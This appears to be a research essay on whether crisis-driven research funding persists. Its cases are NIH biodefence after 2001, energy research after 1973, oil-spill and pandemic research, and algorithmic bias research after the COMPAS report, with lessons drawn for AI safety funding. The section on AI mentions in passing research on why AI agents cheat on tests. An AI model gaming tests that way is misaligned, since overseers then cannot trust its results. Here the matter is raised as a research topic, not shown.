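The increase lasted, although Government Executive's *NIH seeks to sustain increased biological defense funding* (2002) warned that the NIH total for fiscal 2003, which it put at $1.75 billion, might be hard to sustain because budgets were tight and the White House budget office planned to examine new research requests closely. The table below combines NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2009), which covers fiscal 2005 to 2008, with the 2016 edition, which covers 2012 to 2015.

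| Fiscal year | All biodefence ($m) | Anthrax ($m) | Smallpox ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 (old method) | 1,696 | 183 | 187 |
| 2007 (new method) | 1,735 | 160 | 142 |
| 2008 | 1,736 | 134 | 94 |
| 2012 | 1,791 | 84 | 40 |
| 2013 | 1,692 | 70 | 30 |
| 2015 | 1,736 | 53 | 17 |

Funding rose from $42 million before the letters to a peak of $1.75 billion in fiscal 2003. The retained share, meaning the fraction of that increase still there after a given time, is 0.99 after five years and 0.97 after ten, before adjusting for inflation. US consumer prices rose about 17 per cent in the first five years and 27 per cent over all ten, so the adjusted shares are about 0.84 and 0.76. The cost of biomedical research rose faster than consumer prices, so the real ten-year figure is probably nearer 0.7.

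Earlier growth barely affects this result, because the starting level was so low. If biodefence funding had grown only as fast as the rest of the NIH budget after 2001, it would have been well under $100 million in 2005. No second attack on the scale of the anthrax letters occurred to renew the alarm, but natural outbreaks did recur. SARS, bird flu, the 2009 influenza pandemic and Ebola all gave Congress reasons to keep funding an institute that works on infectious disease.

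Unlike the total biodefence budget, funding for anthrax and smallpox research fell sharply between fiscal 2007 and 2015, by two-thirds for anthrax and 88 per cent for smallpox. When funding is below its peak, the share of a surge that remains cannot exceed current funding divided by peak funding, whatever the starting level. At most 33 per cent of the anthrax surge and 12 per cent of the smallpox surge therefore remained, even before adjusting for inflation. The total budget could continue despite these cuts because NIAID had defined biodefence broadly. By 2005 its list of eligible organisms had more than 50 entries, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and salmonella.

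This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone neglected anthrax or smallpox, since research can also end because it succeeded. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, record that the government had by then contracted for 20 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine and 1.7 million of a smallpox drug. The share of funding retained doesn't show whether a budget fell because the problem was solved or because interest faded.

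Counts of the total also differ. Sell and Watson's figure for NIAID's biodefence research drops from $1,681 million in fiscal 2009 to $1,316 million in 2010 and stays near that level, while NIH's own totals remain around $1.7 or $1.8 billion. The two series evidently use different definitions of biodefence research. Using Sell and Watson's estimate for fiscal 2013 would lower the ten-year retained share to about 0.6, which is still high.

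A change in how NIH counts its spending can look like a change in funding. In 2008 it began assigning projects to categories by text mining, and it published totals for fiscal 2007 under both the old and new methods. Research on ageing came to $2,462 million under the old method and $1,879 million under the new one, an apparent cut of almost a quarter, though no project had changed. The biodefence total was $1,735 million under both, because NIH took it from a separate report to the White House budget office. Biodefence totals can therefore be compared across the change, but comparing anthrax figures from 2005 and 2015 would mix the two methods.

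Research funding also held up better than funding for the more practical parts of the response. Sell and Watson compare the president's request for fiscal 2014 with earlier budgets and find grants for state and local preparedness 30 per cent below their 2002 level. Hospital preparedness grants had already fallen from $474 million in 2006 to $375 million in 2012, and the request would have cut them to about $255 million. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) reports that the hospital programme, the only federal source of money for health-system readiness, shrank consistently from 2003 to 2018. According to *Giants on Clay Feet*, local public health laboratories got only "a brief surge" of money after 2001, which paid for equipment, staff and round-the-clock cover.

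One likely reason is that the people who receive research money have an interest in defending it. By February 2002 NIAID had convened expert panels to write a research agenda, and it later funded ten regional research centres and a network of high-security laboratories. Universities with a laboratory to run will lobby for grants. A hospital that has trained its staff for an attack has less to lose when the training money stops, and the public won't notice the gap until the next emergency. It must also have helped that many programmes served more than one purpose. Sell and Watson calculate that 88 per cent of the biodefence money requested for 2014 was for programmes that also had other goals.

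### Whether biodefence displaced other microbiology

Some scientists thought the surge was doing harm. In an open letter in the journal *Science* in March 2005, Altman, Bassler and colleagues, in *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, told the director of NIH that money, institutions and researchers were leaving the rest of microbiology. More than 750 microbiologists signed it, and the main organiser was Richard Ebright of Rutgers University. They compared grants awarded in fiscal 1996–2000 with those awarded from fiscal 2001 to January 2005:

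- grants that mentioned the priority bioweapon agents rose from 33 to 497;
- grants on harmless model organisms, which biologists use to study how microbes work in general, fell from 490 to 289, or by 41 per cent;
- grants on disease-causing microbes outside biodefence fell from 627 to 457, or by 27 per cent.

The signatories said this diverted funds from work of high public-health importance. Miller reported in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 NIH staff scientists made a similar complaint, and the director agreed to meet the organisers.

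NIAID published a detailed reply within two weeks. It argued mainly that the White House, with support from both parties in Congress, had decided to spend about $1.5 billion more on biodefence research, and that another department would have received the money if NIH had not. NIAID's budget for everything other than biodefence grew by 52 per cent between fiscal 2000 and 2005, from $1,744 million to $2,646 million, while its share of NIAID's spending fell from 98 per cent to 61 per cent, as one would expect when Congress adds a new programme on top of the old ones.

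NIAID also attacked the letter's method, and two of its objections can be checked with arithmetic. The periods were unequal, since the first lasted five years and the second four years and four months. Converting the counts to yearly rates reduces the fall for model organisms from 41 to 32 per cent and the fall for other disease-causing microbes from 27 to 16 per cent. The objection is fair, but most of the decline survives it. (If NIH makes few awards in the first months of a fiscal year, the correction should be somewhat larger.)

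The other objection is stronger. The letter counted only grants that passed through four of the standing panels of outside scientists that score applications to NIH. Slides from NIH (2005), dated two months after the letter, show that awards through those four panels fell 46 per cent, from 222 in fiscal 2000 to 119 in 2004. But NIH had been sending more applications to temporary panels attached to those four, and awards through the temporary panels rose from 54 to 123. With both kinds of panel included, awards fell 12 per cent, from 276 to 242. Much of the drop that the signatories had seen was therefore a change in who reviewed the applications.

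The same slides help explain the 12 per cent fall, almost all of which occurred outside NIAID. Awards from NIAID fell from 158 to 154, while awards from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, which pays for much basic research on model organisms, fell from 94 to 71. Biodefence money went to NIAID, so it seems unlikely to have taken grants directly from another institute's budget.

A funding slowdown across the whole of NIH is a more likely cause of the fall in awards. Congress had doubled NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and the agency's purchasing power first peaked in fiscal 2003 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), which was also the first year of the large biodefence budget. The Congressional Research Service notes elsewhere that competition for grants increased during the years of low growth and cuts that followed. In the bacteriology panels, applications rose from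 876 to 982 while awards fell, so the success rate dropped from 32 to 25 per cent. Because the slowdown and the biodefence budget came so close together, microbiologists could easily blame biodefence for the effects of the slowdown.

NIAID's grant counts are only partly reassuring. Its research grants outside biodefence rose from 3,168 in fiscal 2000 to 3,478 in 2003, then fell 6 per cent to an estimated 3,280 in 2005. NIAID blamed the rising cost of each grant, and its figures support this, because the money for these grants rose 9 per cent over the same two years. But the count covers all of the institute's other work, including HIV and allergies, so basic research on bacteria, the subject of the letter, could have shrunk without changing the total much.

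NIAID also acknowledged that it paid for studies of anthrax and plague from general microbiology funds before 2003 and from biodefence funds afterwards. A laboratory that simply continued its plague research could therefore appear in the data as one microbiology grant lost and one biodefence grant gained. NIAID argued that the switch freed general funds for other microbes, which may well be true, and it listed large increases for several of them, such as 270 per cent for salmonella. It didn't give the amounts behind these percentages, so it is hard to tell how much research they represent.

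NIAID's reply overstated its case in saying that biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious disease research. Its director, Anthony Fauci, had moved $233 million out of existing grants to advance an anthrax vaccine, on instructions from the White House budget office. Even when Congress voted new money, the obligations attached to it could cost more than expected, and the rest of the institute then had to cover the difference.

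Miller's *Biodefense spending by the numbers* compared the two sides' data and found no clear picture, but some of the claims can be judged separately. Biodefence grants certainly grew enormously. The signatories were also right that fewer basic bacteriology grants were getting through, although the true fall was much smaller than 41 per cent and the end of the budget doubling explains at least part of it. The claim that biodefence as a whole took its money from other microbiology does not hold, except for a documented $233 million. It is still unclear whether NIAID's steady number of bacteriology awards hid a shift towards biodefence, because the panel figures do not separate biodefence awards from other bacteriology awards.

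Biodefence is more likely to have drawn researchers away from other fields than to have drawn money away from them, and NIAID partly conceded this. Asked whether researchers were leaving other fields for biodefence, it replied that scientists always move towards new areas with many unanswered questions. Biodefence applications were only slightly more likely to succeed (25.9 per cent in fiscal 2004, against 23.5 per cent for other applications), so the odds of winning a grant do not explain the moves. But NIAID also reserved money for biodefence projects that it solicited itself, which may have attracted researchers whose ordinary grant applications had failed.

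### Energy research after the 1973 oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. The US government responded with a large programme of research into alternatives. Congress created a federal energy research agency, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977, and the Solar Energy Research Institute opened the same year. Research spending peaked in the late 1970s, when the Iranian revolution caused a second price shock.

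Oil prices then fell, and the budget fell too. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculated in 2006 that the Department of Energy's research funding had dropped by more than 85 per cent between fiscal 1978 and 2005, after adjusting for inflation. The retained share after 27 years, calculated as for anthrax, was therefore below 0.15. It was lower still, and possibly negative, because the government already funded nuclear energy research before the embargo. Much of the fall came in the 1980s, within about ten years of the peak.

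Several things may explain the large contrast with biodefence. People could judge from the daily price of oil whether the crisis was over, but bioterrorism has no such measure, and a long period without an attack can be read as a reason to stop spending or as proof that the defences work. Politics also changed when Ronald Reagan, who believed that companies should develop energy technology themselves, became president in 1981. Finally, much of the money in the 1970s went to large demonstration plants, which are expensive to run and easy to cancel, rather than to thousands of small university grants.

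The organisations outlasted the surge in funding. The Department of Energy survived Reagan's promise to abolish it, and the solar institute became the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in 1991, after years of much reduced funding. That fits Downs's remark about the agencies a crisis leaves behind. A count of surviving institutions would not have shown that almost all of the surge was lost.

### Oil spills and ring-fenced money

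Setting research money aside at the start might protect it from the changes of mood that affect annual budgets. Two American oil spills allow a rough test of this. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set up a federal research programme and authorised about $22 million a year for its main part, but Congress still had to appropriate the money each year. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the oil company BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects. The resulting Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative had its own board of scientists, who chose the projects without any involvement from Congress.

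The Interior Department's appropriation for oil-spill research stayed at about $6 million a year from the mid-1990s to fiscal 2010, while inflation reduced its value by about 30 per cent. When the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, clean-up crews relied on booms, skimmers and dispersants much like those used after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska 21 years earlier. The presidential commission on the disaster criticised both government and industry for neglecting oil-spill research.

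After Deepwater Horizon, Congress raised the same budget line to about $15 million by fiscal 2012. It was still about $15 million in 2017 and 2022, so the full increase lasted in nominal terms. Adjusted for inflation, about 90% of the increase remained after five years and about 60% after ten.

BP's fund averaged $50 million a year, several times the increase in the annual budget. Changes in government or public mood could not reduce it, and it paid out as planned until it ended in 2020. Its retained share was close to 1 at five years but, counting only grants, fell to zero soon after ten. Ring-fencing protected the money for a fixed term, while the smaller annual appropriation continued.

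Spreading a fixed sum over more years makes a research programme last longer but leaves less to spend each year. Under criminal settlements, BP and Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, paid $500 million for a research programme at the National Academies of Sciences, to be spent over 30 years from 2013. That is less than $17 million a year, about a third of the annual amount from BP's separate ten-year fund.

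This comparison is imperfect. Under a 1991 civil settlement, Exxon also paid $900 million, part of which supported decades of scientific monitoring in Alaska. The Interior Department's budget line draws on a trust fund financed largely by a tax on oil, which probably made it easier to defend than a grant from general taxation. The comparison is therefore between a fund outside Congress's control and a dedicated source that Congress could withhold. It does not show that annual budgets always collapse, though those for energy research show how severe a collapse can be.

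### Pandemic research after COVID-19

NIH funding for research on emerging infectious diseases was already growing before COVID-19. It was $2.053 billion in fiscal 2015, and Fauci (2019) told the Senate that it was about $2.8 billion in 2018. If both figures use the same definition, funding grew 11 per cent a year. At that rate, it would have passed $4.5 billion by 2023 without a pandemic. Comparing 2023 funding with the 2018 figure alone would attribute this expected growth to COVID-19.

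After the emergency pandemic funding of 2020 and 2021, the Biden administration tried to sustain part of the response. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2023) describes the administration's fiscal 2024 request for $2.69 billion reserved for pandemic preparedness at NIH. The money would have been available for five years, outside the annual appropriations process. Together with the administration's other proposals, it would have raised the combined budget of NIH and ARPA-H, a new agency for high-risk health research, by 9.4 per cent.

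Congress did not approve the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, the combined budget fell by 0.7 per cent. NIH's own total shrank for the first time since fiscal 2013, chiefly because a separate research fund created in 2016 was running down. NIH's total has been roughly flat since. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was ready and the problem was well known, but by 2023 the political will had gone.

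Some programmes fared much worse than total funding. In May 2022 NIH awarded about $577 million to nine centres to develop antiviral drugs against viruses with pandemic potential. Less than three years later, in March 2025, NIH under the Trump administration cancelled the grants, saying the pandemic was over. That August the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million.

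Fading attention was only part of the cause, because by 2025 many of the new administration's supporters distrusted both mRNA vaccines and the agencies that had promoted them. The memory of the pandemic had become a reason for cuts. After 2001, by contrast, both parties had supported biodefence. None of the theories of persistence accounts well for a crisis that turns part of the public against the research it prompted governments to fund.

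A proper five-year figure for money first spent in fiscal 2021 is not yet possible because it would need data for fiscal 2026. NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) gives no estimates by category for 2026 or 2027, citing changes in the administration's priorities. NIH (2026) also changed its method again in 2025 to reduce double counting, and warns that some apparent decreases in that year's figures come from the new method.

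### Evidence that does not start from famous cases

All of these cases are subject to selection bias, since people remember events like the anthrax letters and the oil embargo partly because governments reacted so strongly to them. A disaster that changed no budget leaves no surge to measure, so its retained share is undefined. The cases can therefore show how long increases in research funding last, but not how often disasters lead to them.

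Writers on AI policy face the same problem when they look for precedents. The Substack newsletter theoptionspace chose historical warning shots that were well documented and often cited by people in AI governance. It included warning shots that failed to prompt strong action, such as the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, which had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. This avoids studying only successes, but Fukushima is still a famous disaster, and the selection leaves out those that nobody cites.

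*Necessity as the mother of invention* (2014), by Qing Miao and David Popp, examines whether floods, droughts and earthquakes led to more patents for flood control, drought-resistant crops and earthquake-proof buildings, respectively. It covers up to 30 countries over about 25 years, including years without disasters, so the study did not select disasters based on what followed them.

Miao and Popp used weather and earthquake records to measure how physically severe each event was, and then used only the part of the damage that this severity predicted. Comparing total damage with patents would have been misleading, because a country's past investment can affect both. A country that has invested in flood defences for decades probably has many engineers who file patents on flood control, and it suffers little damage when a river rises, while a neighbour without defences has few patents and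 heavy losses. Across such countries, damage would seem to go with less invention. Flood defences don't change how much rain falls, so using physical severity comes much closer to isolating the effect of the disaster.

The study found that disasters led to more patents in the matching technologies, though the strength of the response varied with the type of disaster and the technology. This is better evidence than any of the budget histories that a shock can cause research, because the study could have found no response. But it measures patents, not research budgets. Most patents record inventions by companies, and a government could double its research budget for years before any appeared. The study also tests only whether a response occurs, so it cannot show how much of a budget increase would remain ten years later.

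The method would be hard to apply to AI. Researchers could easily list incidents by severity before looking at how governments responded. But they would also need a measure of severity that doesn't depend on earlier safety work, and AI has no equivalent of rainfall or earthquake magnitude. How far an AI agent gets depends on how well its developer designed the test environment and how quickly someone noticed. A company that has neglected safety research will tend to have worse incidents, so it is hard to separate an incident's severity from the state of the research before it.

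### What carries over to AI

Biodefence is the most encouraging precedent for those who want a lasting increase in funding, and the institutes that test AI models resemble NIAID in some ways. Both can cite a threat that nobody can declare over, and both have a remit wide enough to take on new problems as old ones fade. But for research on a particular problem, such as why agents cheat on tests, the anthrax column is a better guide than the total. A government could keep its AI security budget level for ten years while nearly all of the work an incident had prompted disappeared from it.

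The largest difference is in who pays. Governments are almost the only customers for a smallpox drug, so public budgets cover most of the field. In AI, private spending far exceeds public spending, and companies employ many of the people who could do safety research. A surge in public funding could last for years and still be minor compared with one large developer's decision to expand or close a team. The retained share of a government programme would not measure the effect of such a decision.

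Disasters can also prompt private spending, which sometimes lasts. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American nuclear industry set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and compares their performance. According to theoptionspace, it became the model for an international body after Chernobyl. None of this would appear in a federal research budget. Plant operators had a strong common interest in preventing another accident because one failure could close the whole industry. AI companies share that interest only if they expect the public and regulators to blame all of them for what one does.

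NIAID spent more on work outside biodefence between fiscal 2003 and 2005 but funded fewer grants, because the average grant had become 16 per cent more expensive. In AI, where a government institute competes with company salaries for a small number of specialists, a surge in funding could raise the cost of research faster than the amount of research done. This would show up in a count of researchers or completed projects, but not in budget figures.

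## Research on algorithmic bias after the 2016 COMPAS report

Algorithmic bias has the longest record of any research field affected by an AI scandal. In May 2016 the non-profit American newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which reported that COMPAS, a computer score that predicts whether defendants will commit new crimes, was biased against black people. Over the next ten years researchers published hundreds of papers on algorithmic bias and built a large annual conference, while the US government funded such work and then cancelled part of it. Unlike anthrax research at NIH, bias research has no budget line of its own, so most of the evidence of its growth comes from counting papers.

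### What ProPublica reported

COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 based on 137 questions, which defendants answer themselves or officials fill in from criminal records. The questions don't include race, but one of the score's designers told ProPublica that it was hard to leave out everything correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, without losing accuracy. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In some states, judges also saw them at sentencing. In Wisconsin, a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools had a plea deal for one year in jail. After seeing his high scores, the judge rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have imposed without COMPAS.

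ProPublica obtained the Broward County scores for 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to arrest records. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, it treated a medium or high score (5 or above) as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as proof that they had. For the 7,214 people with two years of records, its counts give these results:

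| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Of those who reoffended, scored low | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Of those who scored medium or high, reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a medium or high score, and white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to have received a low score.

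Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and defends the score by appealing to predictive parity, meaning that a high score is equally reliable for both groups. The fourth row roughly supports this. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had neglected the difference in reoffending rates and had inflated the errors by counting medium scores as predictions of crime.

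ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* replied that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, at three to one. It also cited a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, in which black defendants were still 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. But ProPublica wrongly claimed that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. By its own counts, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of black defendants. ProPublica had relied on a ratio that measures how far such a score should raise the estimated risk above the group's starting rate. The ratio was larger for white defendants, but not by enough to offset their lower starting rate.

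### How the dispute became a mathematical problem

Both sides had calculated their main figures correctly, and within months researchers proved that the figures could hardly have come out otherwise. The statistician Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, took Northpointe's idea of fairness, which comes from educational and psychological testing, and worked out what it implies for errors. Her result is an identity, an equation that holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions:

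FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

Each term describes one group of defendants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of those rated high-risk who reoffend;
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rated low-risk;
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the score rated high-risk.

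Suppose a risk score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend, and the score correctly rates 350 of them high-risk. Those 350 are 60 per cent of everyone rated high-risk, so another 233 people receive that rating wrongly. That is 47 per cent of the 500 people who do not reoffend, which is the group's false positive rate. In the second group the base rate is 0.3, so 300 people reoffend. The score correctly rates 210 of them high-risk and wrongly gives 140 others the same rating. Since 700 people in this group do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 20 per cent. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk if they are in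 the first group.

The score's designers could make the false positive rates equal, but another measure would have to change. Lowering the first group's rate to 20 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would mean missing 70 per cent of that group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. Alternatively, the designers could let a high rating correspond to different probabilities of reoffending in different groups, which would violate Northpointe's standard.

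The same equation implies that if COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for black and white defendants in Broward County, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants, because they were rearrested at a higher rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, so most of the gap was unavoidable for a score that met Northpointe's standard and missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups.

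Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They set out three conditions. Of the people in each group who score 30 per cent, for example, 30 per cent should reoffend. People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do. No score can meet all three conditions unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. A score can come close to meeting all three only if one of those exceptions nearly holds.

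These proofs show that a better algorithm could not satisfy everybody. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, they apply equally to a judge who estimates risk without a computer, so abandoning COMPAS would not remove the conflict. The proofs do not establish which kind of error matters more, and Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation. Chouldechova went a little further by calculating how the errors could affect jail time. Under a simple rule that gives ten months in jail to everyone rated high-risk and none to everyone else, her formula implies that black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would have served about two months more on average than white defendants who did not reoffend. She concluded that equal error rates may sometimes be worth having even though they make the score less fair by the testing standard.

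### How far the field grew, and why

Research on bias in computer systems existed well before ProPublica's investigation. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) dates the field to around 2009, and computer scientists had held workshops on fairness in machine learning since 2014. ProPublica's method followed a 2006 study of 532 residents of a work-release programme, in which Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army used the same kind of table to test a different risk score. He found that the score wrongly classed 42.7 per cent of African Americans as high-risk, against 27.7 per cent of white people. The disparity was similar in kind to the one ProPublica found in Broward County, though smaller, and no comparable wave of research followed. In 2014 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, asked the federal sentencing commission to study bias in risk scores, but it did not.

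Several reviews found that research on algorithmic bias began to grow rapidly shortly after 2016. *Exposing Algorithmic Discrimination and Its Consequences in Modern Society* (2023) examined 97 papers that had uncovered discrimination by algorithms. The first dated from 2009, and the yearly number rose gradually from 2013, jumped in 2018 and peaked in 2022. *Software Fairness* (2022) surveyed research on fairness in software engineering and found that 92.68 per cent of the papers had appeared since 2017. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (2025) found the same timing for work on equity in computing, with fewer than five papers a year before 2018.

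The conference now called FAccT, for Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, first met in 2018. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) collected 224 papers from the conference's first four years and found that fairness and machine learning were the dominant topics. The conference received 725 submissions in 2024.

A second period of growth began after 2021. *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) searched the main computing databases and kept 692 papers on AI bias after screening them for relevance. The number published each year grew gradually from 2015, reaching 53 in 2021, and then rose to 145 in 2023. The paper links this rise to the spread of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which makes the COMPAS report an unlikely cause.

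The earlier rise is easier to connect with COMPAS, but the counts alone cannot prove the connection. They are totals rather than shares of all AI papers, and AI research as a whole was growing quickly. Other scandals could also have contributed. In 2018 researchers showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on light-skinned men, and Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs. The most direct evidence that ProPublica's report affected research is in the papers themselves. Papers by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues both took up the COMPAS dispute within months, and Chouldechova used the data that ProPublica had released.

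Whiteacre's 2006 study already had the finding. The response in 2016 seems to have been different because ProPublica had a national audience, named defendants and a free dataset, and because a small community of computer scientists by then had the tools to analyse it. Birkland's work on disasters would predict a stronger response where such a group already exists. In other respects COMPAS fits his definition of a focusing event poorly, since courts had used the score for years and the only sudden event was its exposure.

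Public funding came later and was modest. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most federal research in computer science at universities, started a programme with Amazon called Fairness in Artificial Intelligence. Each was to contribute up to $10 million over three years, and NSF chose the projects. The programme's budget of less than $7 million a year was far smaller than NIH's spending on biodefence. It is doubtful that COMPAS explains the programme, because Amazon's own recruiting and facial-analysis tools had by then drawn accusations of bias. NSF made three rounds of awards and ran no further competition under the programme's name. The dedicated funding ended on schedule, as BP's fund for oil-spill research did, some time before the political turn against such work.

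### How one dataset shaped the research

ProPublica put its Broward County data online for anyone to use. Researchers could then test new methods for making algorithms fairer without negotiating with a court for access to data. The records described real people and included their race and later arrests. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) called the ProPublica data perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field.

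In 2021 *It's COMPASlicated*, a paper by Bao, Zhou and colleagues in computer science, criminal justice and psychology, argued that this convenience had misled the field. It first noted that a fairness test requires data on who committed another crime, but the dataset records only who was arrested again. If police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, a black man and a white man who behave identically will have different chances of rearrest. An algorithm can match the recorded outcomes perfectly and still reproduce police bias. Past arrests, which help determine the scores, can be biased in the same way.

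Bao and co-authors also describe how a flawed dataset became hard to avoid. An influential paper uses it, and later authors repeat the experiment so that they can compare results. Reviewers come to expect the comparison and may reject a paper that leaves it out. Computer science conferences also give authors only a few days to answer reviewers, who may ask for an extra experiment. A free dataset can be ready in that time, while permission to use court records may take months. One of Bao's co-authors had also repeatedly seen manuscripts that mistook a high-risk rating for the outcome a defendant would want, because the dataset coded it as "positive".

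The larger objection is that this research studied the part of the problem that was easiest to measure. Judges often ignore risk scores, and some studies suggest that they do so more often for black defendants. A fairer score may therefore change nothing in court. For the people affected, it matters more whether using any score widens or narrows racial gaps compared with leaving the decision to judges. Adjusting the COMPAS data cannot show this. Bao and colleagues advised researchers to stop using criminal justice data as a general test of fairness methods, to use simulations when they only needed an example, and to work with specialists when they wanted to change the courts.

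At least some of the narrowing is defensible, because a shared dataset lets researchers check one another's work. ProPublica had made its data public, so others could find a serious mistake in the files and work out which results it affected. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* reports that ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off only to people who did not reoffend, so the data contain too many reoffenders. This inflates the base rate and the PPV. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, so the mistake does not affect that rate or ProPublica's best-known finding, which is based on it.

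Chouldechova noted that data-driven scores tend to predict better than professionals' unaided judgement, and that human decisions may also be biased. She thought the sensible response to bad headlines was to make sure the scores were free of measurable biases. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) described COMPAS as extremely useful for drawing attention to algorithmic fairness, but as having several limitations as a benchmark for all kinds of fairness studies.

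Criticism of the COMPAS data mostly damages papers that claim their method makes decisions fairer and offer results on COMPAS as proof. Those claims depend entirely on whether rearrest is a good measure of crime. The impossibility results hold for any data, so errors in the Broward County records cannot weaken them.

It is also doubtful that COMPAS caused the field's narrow focus. Psychologists had defined the fairness of tests statistically for decades, and computer scientists were also defining fairness statistically before 2016. COMPAS gave them a standard dataset for this work, and researchers kept using it. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledged the concerns that Bao and colleagues had raised but used COMPAS anyway to compare its results with earlier ones. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) used it as a case study more than nine years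 after ProPublica's report.

The field as a whole broadened. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) sorted papers from FAccT and a similar conference into abstract and concrete ones. The two kinds had been fairly evenly balanced for three years, but in 2021 there were 107 concrete papers and 73 abstract ones. Of the 325 papers accepted at FAccT in 2026, 40 were mainly about power and practice, 30 about law and policy, and 30 about ethical foundations. Evaluation was still the largest category, with 115. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) had warned that early ways of framing AI's problems could become hard to change. In bias research, this happened to a test procedure more than to the choice of subjects, without any funder having to decide on it.

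### The grant terminations of 2025

On 18 April 2025 NSF announced that it was ending grants that did not fit its priorities, including those on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion. By the summer it had ended more than 1,500 grants across all subjects. The terminations followed President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, and a Senate committee under Ted Cruz had already published a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that it accused of promoting diversity and related aims. Research on algorithmic bias was easy to target because it is hard to propose a study of whether a system treats racial groups differently without mentioning race, bias or equity. In the same period, American officials removed references to fairness from documents that guided the government's AI institute.

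Some of the terminated NSF awards funded research on algorithmic bias, but it is hard to estimate how much money the field lost. NSF has no budget category for this research, so someone would have to read the titles and abstracts of the terminated awards and decide which ones qualify. The full value of those awards would also overstate the loss, because the researchers had already spent part of the money.

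Courts restored some grants but not others. In June 2025 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ordered NSF and two other agencies to reinstate grants to University of California researchers. The preliminary order holds only until the case is decided or a higher court changes it, and it did not cover researchers elsewhere. In August a judge in New York denied 16 states' request to block NSF's new policy, and in September a judge in Washington declined to restore grants for a group of unions and associations. Both judges doubted they could order the payments, since claims for money under a federal contract or grant generally belong in a separate court. Whether bias researchers got their grants back therefore depended largely on where they worked.

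Like the mRNA vaccine projects cancelled in the same year, bias research lost support because a new administration objected to it. Another research problem had not displaced it, and NSF kept AI among its priorities throughout. Attention had not faded in the way Downs described, and the attention the field attracted may even have made it easier for the administration to find.

Publication had not fallen by early 2026. Shrestha and colleagues count 154 papers in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 32 in the part of 2026 they cover. The FAccT conference received 812 submissions for 2025, 12 per cent more than the year before, and 985 for 2026, a further rise of 21 per cent. The 2026 deadline fell nearly nine months after NSF's announcement. Accepted papers rose even faster, from 218 to 325, but that comparison is less useful because the conference began letting authors revise and resubmit in 2026, and two-thirds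 of that year's accepted papers came through that route.

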